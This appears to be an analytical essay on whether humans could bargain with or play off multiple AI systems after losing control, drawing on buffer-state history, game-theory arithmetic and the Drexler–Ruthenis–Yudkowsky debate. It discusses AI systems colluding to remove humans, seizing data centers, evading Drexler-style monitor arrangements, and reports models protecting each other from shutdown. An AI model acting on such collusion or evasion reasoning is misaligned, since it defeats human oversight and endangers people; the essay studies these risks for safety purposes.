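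If humans had lost control everywhere, no stronger outsider would be left to enforce an agreement. A reader of Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposed that groups committed to never building AI could act as neutral arbiters. These groups might settle disputes about what an agreement meant, but they could not force a powerful AI to accept their decision.

With many AI systems, unlike with a single ruler, some systems could enforce an agreement against others. In the river example, a system that cheats while the other thirty-nine hold back gains 2.9 units, and the others lose 0.1 each, or 3.9 in total. Together they would benefit from stopping it, even if that took 3 units. But no single system would give up more than 0.1 to do so, and each would prefer to leave the job to another. Humans could solve this problem by paying one system to act.

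If humans paid the enforcer by letting it keep the computers it took from cheaters, every punishment would make it stronger, until it might be able to ignore the agreement. It would also have a reason to accuse innocent systems. Humans would be safer paying it in something that did not add to its power, and letting several systems with different goals share the work.

Penalties would have to be larger if cheating could go unnoticed. If a system could gain 2.9 units by cheating and humans had a 50 percent chance of discovering it, only a penalty of more than 5.8 units would deter it. Rival systems might be good inspectors because they would have an incentive to catch each other, but humans would need independent evidence, such as electricity meter readings, to check their accusations. Humans would also need to choose inspectors that would not all miss the same violations.

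Humans' reputation could matter more with many systems than with one. Redwood Research points out that AIs unsure whether humans will keep their word will need more generous terms. A system that would accept a guaranteed payment of 10 units would want about 20 if it thought humans had a 50 percent chance of paying. Humans could secure later deals on less generous terms by visibly honoring the first few. But if they cheated one system, all the others might learn of it and raise their demands.

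People would start with a poor reputation because, as Forethought notes, they routinely lie to AI systems when testing them. An AI might suspect that even the record of past payments was part of a test. Escaped systems could compare experiences, so they might believe an honest record more readily than systems still in a laboratory would.

### Divisions among humans

Humans are also divided into many parties, and AI systems could use this against them. An AI that needs one power grid can ask ten countries for offers and take the cheapest. If one country refuses on principle, a neighbor may make the sale instead.

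Suppose ten countries have agreed not to sell electricity to a dangerous AI, and a sale would reduce each country's security by 5 units. If the AI pays one country 20 units, that country gains 15 overall, although the ten together lose 50 in security. The other nine would lose 45, so they could pay the seller more than 15 to refuse and still be better off. But each of the nine could then threaten to sell as well and demand the same payment. An AI with plenty of resources could also keep raising its offer.

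Division can make a group harder to bargain with even when it wants an agreement. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham (2013) collected annual data on the internal structure of self-determination movements and found that the more divided ones were much more likely to end up in civil war. Cunningham argues that division makes it harder for the two sides to judge each other and to trust each other's promises. If one government offered an AI a truce while another prepared an attack, the AI might reasonably doubt that the truce would protect it.

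Some humans might also protect an AI that was breaking an agreement. Stedman found that governments backing a spoiler were often slow to admit what it was doing, partly because groups at home supported the spoiler. A country whose factories and hospitals relied on one of the AI systems could also be reluctant to see that system punished.

A joint human negotiator could stop countries from undercutting each other and make promises on behalf of them all. But the AIs would then need to bribe, threaten or persuade only one person or committee. If every government had to approve the result, any one of them could hold out for better terms. An AI that expected a better deal from the next government would also have a reason to wait. Argentina's creditors got their settlement only after an election brought in a president who was willing to pay.

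## Weak parties between rival great powers

A weaker party plays stronger rivals off against each other when it gains by making them compete for its cooperation. Small nations have tried this for centuries, and people who hope that humans could hold their own among rival AI systems often cite them as a precedent. Some of these nations kept their independence for generations, but others disappeared because the rivals around them agreed to divide them.

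### Nations that gained from a rivalry

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, were a confederacy of five nations, later six, in what is now New York State. French Canada lay to their north and the English colonies to their south and east. In the summer of 1701, they made peace with France and its Native allies at Montreal and promised to stay neutral in wars between France and England. At about the same time, their envoys in Albany gave the English king a deed to a vast hunting territory around the Great Lakes, much of which they did not control. For most of the next six decades, both empires courted the Haudenosaunee with gifts, guns and gunpowder to win their warriors as allies, or at least to keep them from joining the other side.

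This ended when France gave up Canada in 1763, four years after hundreds of Haudenosaunee warriors helped the British capture Fort Niagara. The British commander in North America, Jeffery Amherst, had already cut back the gifts and gunpowder, since Britain no longer had a rival to outbid. Many Senecas, the westernmost of the six nations, joined other Native peoples in a war against the British in 1763. Britain then brought back the gifts and tried to keep settlers east of the Appalachian Mountains, so the threat of a costly war still gave Native peoples some bargaining power without the French.

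Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991), a history of the neighboring Great Lakes region, explains relations between Native peoples and Europeans there in a similar way. Neither side could get what it wanted by force, so each had to find other ways to win the other's cooperation. White ends the story in 1815, when the United States no longer had to compete with Britain for the region's peoples and could increasingly dictate terms to them.

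Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its lands east of the Mekong. King Chulalongkorn had hoped for British help, but Britain advised him to accept the French terms. Three years later, Britain and France agreed, without Siam's participation, to keep their troops out of central Siam so that it would separate their colonies. By 1909 Siam had also ceded western Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain, but it never became a colony.

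Egypt did better for a while during the Cold War. In 1955 its leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, arranged to buy Soviet-bloc weapons, and the United States and Britain then offered to help pay for a dam at Aswan. They withdrew the offer in 1956, and the Soviet Union later financed the dam. Egypt also received large shipments of American wheat until the mid-1960s. After losing a war with Israel in 1967, Egypt relied so heavily on Soviet weapons that it had little room to bargain. Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, expelled most of the Soviet military advisers in 1972 and gradually changed sides. The United States then helped Egypt recover the Sinai Peninsula from Israel and gave it billions of dollars in aid.

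In 1948 Joseph Stalin expelled Yugoslavia from the Soviet-led group of communist parties, and its communist neighbors cut off trade. To weaken Soviet control of eastern Europe, the United States sent Yugoslavia food, loans and weapons, even though it remained communist. In 1955 the new Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, flew to Belgrade to repair relations, and Yugoslavia went on to trade with both sides for decades. Yugoslavia's cooperation lost most of its value when the Cold War ended, and in 1991 the country began to break up in a series of wars. Debt and conflict between its republics were more direct causes, but the great powers no longer had much reason to pay to hold it together.

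A small country can also influence a great power from inside an alliance. The political scientist Robert Keohane described in *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971) how allies negotiated with the American government as a whole and also worked with individual agencies, such as the armed forces, and with sympathetic groups among the American public. In *Influencing the United States*, James updates Keohane's list of tactics to bargaining, lobbying, and building political and institutional bonds. In *Hegemoninen valta neuvottelumenestyksen kompastinkivenä*, Kivimäki describes Indonesia's negotiations with the United States between 1947 and 1990 as a success for Indonesia and argues that American power was a liability in those talks.

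Lobbying works because a great power is divided inside. An American general and an American senator may want different things from the same ally.

### Nations that their neighbors divided

In the early 1770s, Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was alarmed at how much Russia might gain. Frederick II of Prussia favored a bargain in which Russia, Austria and Prussia would each take land from Poland instead of fighting one another. They did so in 1772, and Poland lost almost a third of its territory.

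Poland then tried to play them off against each other, allying with Prussia against Russia in 1790. Prussia wanted the cities of Danzig and Thorn, which the Polish parliament refused to give up. When Russia invaded Poland in 1792, Prussia did not help its ally. The next year it accepted a better offer from Russia, a second partition of Poland that gave Prussia both cities and much more. In 1795 the three neighbors took what was left.

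A century later, European powers dealt with much of Africa in a similar way. Fourteen states, including Britain, France, Germany, Portugal and the United States, met at the Berlin Conference from November 1884 to February 1885. No African government took part. The conference set rules for trade on the Congo and Niger rivers, and it required any power that claimed new land on the African coast to notify the others and establish some authority there. These rules helped the powers expand without fighting each other. The powers settled most of the continent's borders later, in treaties among themselves, rather than at the conference.

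By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent in Africa. Ethiopia had bought rifles from several European countries, including Italy, and in 1896 it used them to defeat an Italian invasion at Adwa. Competition among the sellers helped Ethiopia mainly by making it harder to conquer.

### How often buffer states lost their independence

A buffer state is a small independent state between two larger rivals. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states, where "death" means formally losing control of foreign policy to another state. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain strength or a better position. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to seize it first. Fazal also found only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival.

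Such deaths were common before 1945. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) reports that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. One of them was Korea, whose king had tried to use Russia to hold off Japan. Japan defeated Russia in 1905 and annexed Korea five years later.

Even these figures probably leave out many victims. A standard research list counts only 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization* by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths. To qualify, a state generally needed diplomats from both Britain and France. Butcher and Griffiths count about 219. Herat, a state in what is now Afghanistan that lasted from 1829 to 1863, is much less well known than Siam.

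People who judge a strategy from the cases they remember can overestimate how often it works if they remember survivors more than victims. Suppose that 100 weak states tried to play their neighbors off against each other and 20 survived. If people remember 90 percent of the survivors but only 10 percent of the victims, they will recall 18 successes and 8 failures, and conclude that the strategy works about 69 percent of the time.

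Researchers have questioned whether buffer states die because of their location. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that involvement in a territorial dispute also reliably predicted a state's death. Such disputes might create both the rivalries around a buffer and the wars that destroy it. *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of Lemke's *How States Die*, tested both explanations. It found strong support for the idea that being a buffer is dangerous, and none for the idea that territorial disagreements explain the danger. Buffer states also lost more of their wars.

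Trade gave weak states little protection. Fazal notes that Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never established diplomatic missions there, and later conquered them. African and Asian countries that had only commercial deals with imperial powers were more likely to die than countries that hosted their embassies and consulates. The embassies themselves may not have protected anyone, since an empire planning a conquest might not bother to open one. But the pattern weakens the hope that AI systems would spare humans because of trade.

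Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest, which the United States and many newly independent countries supported, and warns that such norms weaken unless states enforce them. Long, in *Small States, Great Power?*, also thinks that norms, institutions and the policy of the strongest power protect small states. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2017) says small states prefer to work through international organizations because these constrain large states and make diplomacy cheaper. Egypt and Yugoslavia were thus playing rival great powers against each other in an unusually safe period. AI systems outside human control would have no norm against taking what belonged to humans unless they created one themselves.

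Fazal reports that about half the states that died violently after 1816 later regained their independence, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of recovery. Poland regained its independence in 1918, after revolution or defeat had broken all three empires that had divided it. So a weak party can outlast its rulers' alliance, but Poland's recovery took 123 years, and Poland still had millions of people who wanted their own state. Humans could hope for a similar recovery only if AI systems left enough people alive and able to organize.

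### Why some buffers survive

Fazal finds in *State Death* that buffer states tend to die, except in rare cases where something limits their neighbors' resources or incentives. Doğan, Karagözoğlu and colleagues (2022) use game theory to model one such limit in *Titans that Clash and a State that Buffers*. In their model, three states lie in a row. The two outer states can fight each other only after one of them has captured the middle state, which never attacks anyone. The middle state is certain to survive only if each outer state expects that, if it captured the middle state, the other would attack it and have the advantage.

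For example, suppose that each outer region is worth 40 units, the middle region is worth 20, and starting a war between the outer states costs 5. The winner of that war gets all 100 units. Each side decides how much effort to put into the fighting, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If a unit of effort costs the conqueror of the middle region c and costs its rival r, they can expect to gain, after paying for their effort,

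conqueror: 100 × (r / (c + r))²

rival: 100 × (c / (c + r))²

If effort costs both sides the same, each can expect 25 units from the war. The rival would get only 20 after the cost of starting it, so it does better to keep its 40 units and not attack. The conqueror can therefore keep the middle region and finish with 60.

Now suppose that the conqueror must use three times as many resources as its rival for the same effort, perhaps because it has to hold down a rebellious population. The rival can expect 56.25 units from a war, or 51.25 after subtracting what it loses by starting one, so it will attack. The conqueror can expect only 6.25. Each outer state would rather keep its original 40 units, so neither attacks the middle one.

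The calculation is discouraging for humans who hope that a balance of power will protect them. When the rivals were evenly matched, one of them could take the middle region peacefully because they feared fighting each other. An AI system that seized human power stations and data centers would probably also become stronger, so its rival would be less able to punish it. Humans could improve their position by forcing an AI to use more resources to hold whatever it seized. For instance, if skilled workers refused to run a captured power station, the AI would have to divert robots from other work, and its rivals would have a better chance against it.

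### When playing off works

The historical cases suggest four conditions for success:

- The weak party has something that each rival wants.
- Taking it by force would cost a rival more than paying for it.
- The rivalry lasts.
- The weak party can switch sides, and the rivals believe that it might.

| Weak party | What the rivals wanted | Did conquest cost more than payment? | Did the rivalry last? | Could it switch sides? |
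|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee | Warriors or neutrality | Yes | Until France's defeat | Yes |
| Siam | Trade and a gap between colonies | Yes for its center, no for its outer lands | Yes, though the rivals made agreements | Barely |
| Egypt | Influence in the Middle East | Yes | Yes | Yes, with difficulty after 1967 |
| Yugoslavia | Distance from the other bloc | Yes | Until the late 1980s | Partly |
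| Poland | Mainly land | No | Not strongly enough to prevent a deal | It tried, but its new ally deserted it |
| Most African states | Mainly land and trade | No | Yes, but under agreed rules | Rarely |

These conditions come from the cases they explain, so the table does not test them independently. It is also easy to decide afterward that a conquest would have brought more loss than gain because nobody attempted it.

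Whether rivals can seize what the weak party offers seems especially important. Rivals could divide Polish land without Polish consent, but neither empire could obtain the willing help of Haudenosaunee warriors by force. Humans would have both kinds of asset. AI systems could seize and divide a power station or a stock of chips, but they would need people's cooperation to use skills that nobody had written down, at least until robots learned them.

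Any success would also end sooner if the balance of power changed quickly. A rivalry with a 2 percent chance of ending each year has about a 30 percent chance of lasting sixty years, roughly as long as Haudenosaunee neutrality did. If AI systems overtook each other so fast that the chance was 2 percent each week, humans would have about a 30 percent chance of keeping their position for sixty weeks.

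### The tribe and the two colonizing nations

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI safety, thinks humans could not play AI systems far more capable than themselves off against each other, even if those systems had nothing in common. Ruthenis argues that strong rivals talk to each other faster and better than either talks to a weaker party.

Ruthenis illustrates this with a story about a clever member of a preindustrial tribe. Two industrial nations, old enemies, arrive to colonize the tribe's land. The tribe member knows where to find the resources they want and sees a chance to decide which nation wins. He meets both, passes some of each one's secrets to the other, and then chooses a side. He offers to lead the other nation into a trap if his chosen partner will protect the tribe's people and share its wealth with them.

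His partner takes the offer seriously, because the tribe asks for little in return and the partner would like to hurt its enemy. But it meets that enemy many times before it sees the tribe member again. In one of those meetings, it gains a small advantage in an argument by hinting that the tribe dislikes the enemy. The enemy grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work and the offer less valuable. After several such exchanges, both nations know about the scheme. The enemy can now make a counteroffer, and it has much more to give than the tribe does. The two nations make a deal that harms the tribe.

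Neither nation needs to like or trust the other for this to happen. It happens because they have more opportunities to adjust their bargain, and each adjustment favors the parties negotiating it. If two AI systems exchanged one proposal a second and humans replied once a day, the systems could exchange 86,400 proposals between human replies. They might also be discussing how to divide most of the planet, and then a human offer of a few data centers would hardly matter.

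Ruthenis also accepts two technical arguments but thinks the case does not need them. In the first, very capable systems all come to reason in much the same way, because good reasoning leads to the same answers. Each could then predict that the others would join a plot if it did, so they could cooperate without communicating. In the second, the systems inspect each other's code and build a successor whose goals combine all of theirs, then hand it their resources and trust it to divide the gains. Humans could not join either arrangement, because they could not reason like the systems or verify the successor's goals.

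One reader objected that colonizers spent much of their time fighting each other, and that Native nations often took sides. Some of these nations fared better than others, partly because of the allies they chose. Ruthenis asked in reply how often colonized peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides.

The earlier cases support parts of both positions. Russia outbid Poland for Prussia's help, much as the enemy nation outbids the tribe in the story. But Haudenosaunee envoys traveled regularly to both Montreal and Albany, so they knew the rivals well and could talk to them quickly, while the two empires made their largest decisions across the Atlantic. This fits Ruthenis's idea that communication matters, but it also shows that the weaker party sometimes communicates well enough. Humans would have trouble keeping up with AI systems in the same way unless they had trustworthy AI negotiators.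 Britain and France reached their 1896 agreement without Siam, but it helped Siam survive because both empires wanted a gap between their colonies more than they wanted the land.

### Arrangements that make collusion difficult

Eric Drexler objects to the assumption that capable AI systems will always conspire. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes dividing large tasks among competing systems. Some would draft plans and others would look for flaws in them. Humans would choose a plan, and separate systems would carry it out and monitor the results. A system that joined a plot would have to rely on every critic and monitor to keep quiet.

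Suppose a plot needs the silence of twenty systems, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent.

If all twenty reason alike and make the same choice, the chance is only 10 percent. Drexler therefore recommends systems with different training, knowledge and goals, and treats several copies of one system as a single source of information. In tests, current models have sometimes protected one another from shutdown without being asked, so people could not rely on differences in design alone.

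Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion harder. Most of them depend on humans deciding how the systems run.

| Condition | Would it hold after a loss of control? |
|---|---|
| Many systems would have to join the plot | Possibly |
| One defector would ruin it | Only if humans could act on a warning |
| The systems have different histories and goals | Possibly |
| They can communicate only through limited channels | No, unless humans could cut their networks |
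| Each makes a single decision that others can barely observe | Probably not |
| They lack shared knowledge of their situation | Probably not |

A software engineer who answered Ruthenis made a similar proposal. A company could have an AI model check a medical treatment plan, then erase the model's memory of the request before having it check a building design. The model would not know who had sent either request or whether anyone was watching, so it would have little opportunity to negotiate. Companies could do this with systems they controlled, but an escaped system could keep its memory and contact anyone it liked.

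Drexler argues only that people can build some arrangements of AI systems that resist collusion, so an example of an arrangement that fails does not refute him.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that misaligned AI would probably destroy humanity, told Drexler in an online discussion that it is hubris to think humans can make twenty systems betray each other when the systems are much smarter than humans and can all do better by cooperating. Each system, he argued, could estimate how the others think and cooperate with those that seemed likely to do the same. Humans could not make such estimates, so they could not join in this cooperation. If humans did understand AI systems that well, they would not need several, because they could make a deal with one or build one that they knew would cooperate.

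Yudkowsky agreed that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but he asked what those systems could do to stop someone from building stronger ones six months later. Drexler replied that the weaker systems could help people prepare defenses by designing equipment, planning strategy and testing the plans with simulated attacks. He said the defenders would move first and could gather large physical resources before any stronger system appeared. Yudkowsky thought it would be safer to use one AI that worked on a narrow engineering problem and never thought about minds, because systems that watch each other for deception have to become good at reasoning about deception.

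Other participants argued about whether rival systems have a reason to cooperate. One pointed out that two systems that each want to remake the universe must eventually come into conflict, so any alliance between them is temporary. Another replied that a temporary alliance is enough to defeat humans, because if humans might switch both systems off, both would do better to remove the humans and then flip a coin to decide which of them gets everything.

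The coin flip also shows how much humans would have to offer a system to betray a plot. Suppose that a plot by two equally strong systems would win 100 units and that each system values every unit equally. Each can expect 50 from the plot, so humans would have to offer one of them more than half the total. If forty equally strong systems took part, each could expect only 2.5, so any believable offer above 2.5 would be enough to persuade one of them.

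The other thirty-nine could then make a counteroffer, as in Ruthenis's story. If each gave up 0.1 units, the possible defector would get 6.4. But every member could make the same threat, and giving each of the forty 6.4 units would take 256 units, and the plot would win only 100. Hold-outs could therefore disrupt a conspiracy among AIs too. Systems that could read each other's intentions as well as Yudkowsky expects might rule out such threats in advance.

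Making a deal with a defector would help only if humans could use its information and protect it afterward. If the other thirty-nine systems could win an open fight, they would not need to keep their plot secret.

### A coalition around human interests

The more hopeful reply to Yudkowsky is that some of the systems might be partly aligned, sharing some human goals but not others. These systems would have a natural basis for an alliance because they would all care about humans to some extent, whereas misaligned systems with unrelated goals would have no more in common with each other than with humans.

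The participant who made this reply gave the example of two systems that both want to preserve humanity, but one wants to remove pleasure from human life and the other wants to greatly increase it. They could compromise by preserving humanity and leaving pleasure alone. Their faults partly cancel out, so the alliance would treat humans better than either system would alone. Any faults that all the systems had learned from similar training would remain.

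The same participant compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. A critic answered that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much to defeat Germany, and that democracies often cooperate with dictatorships when it benefits them. Stalin had also made a pact with Hitler in 1939, and they divided Poland again. The war is better evidence that powers with little in common will join forces against a shared enemy. This would help humans if they needed allies against a dangerous AI, but it would harm them if AI systems united against humanity.

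Such a coalition would also need enough strength. If four of forty equally powerful systems were partly aligned, they would lose to the other thirty-six acting together. But if those thirty-six split into nine hostile groups of four, the partly aligned group would be as strong as any of the others, and human help might decide which group came out ahead. *The Polarity Problem* describes a similar hope that humans could keep some influence as junior members of a coalition.

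### What each side assumes

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides assume different situations. Drexler's proposal starts with people in charge of the systems, so it can help prevent a loss of control but offers much less after one. Ruthenis and Yudkowsky imagine systems so much more capable than humans that they could conquer them with little effort, and so would have no reason to compete with each other for human cooperation.

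Ruthenis and Yudkowsky also assume that the systems can reach agreements with each other and expect those agreements to hold. Otherwise, a dominant system could break a deal to share the gains as soon as humans were gone, and a weaker system might be safer if humans kept some power. Code inspection might solve this problem, but nobody has shown that one advanced system could verify another's goals well enough to trust it. Prussia, Russia and Austria partitioned Poland without such proof, since each could immediately occupy its share and had an army to defend it. AI systems could likewise divide up data centers, with each one immediately taking control of its share and defending it.

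The coalition reply depends on at least one strong party caring what happens to the weak one, a condition missing from the four historical ones. Humans would then not need to bargain as well as the AI systems do, because partly aligned systems would bargain partly on their behalf. But people would have to give those systems suitable goals before losing control, and then tell them apart from systems that only pretended to care.
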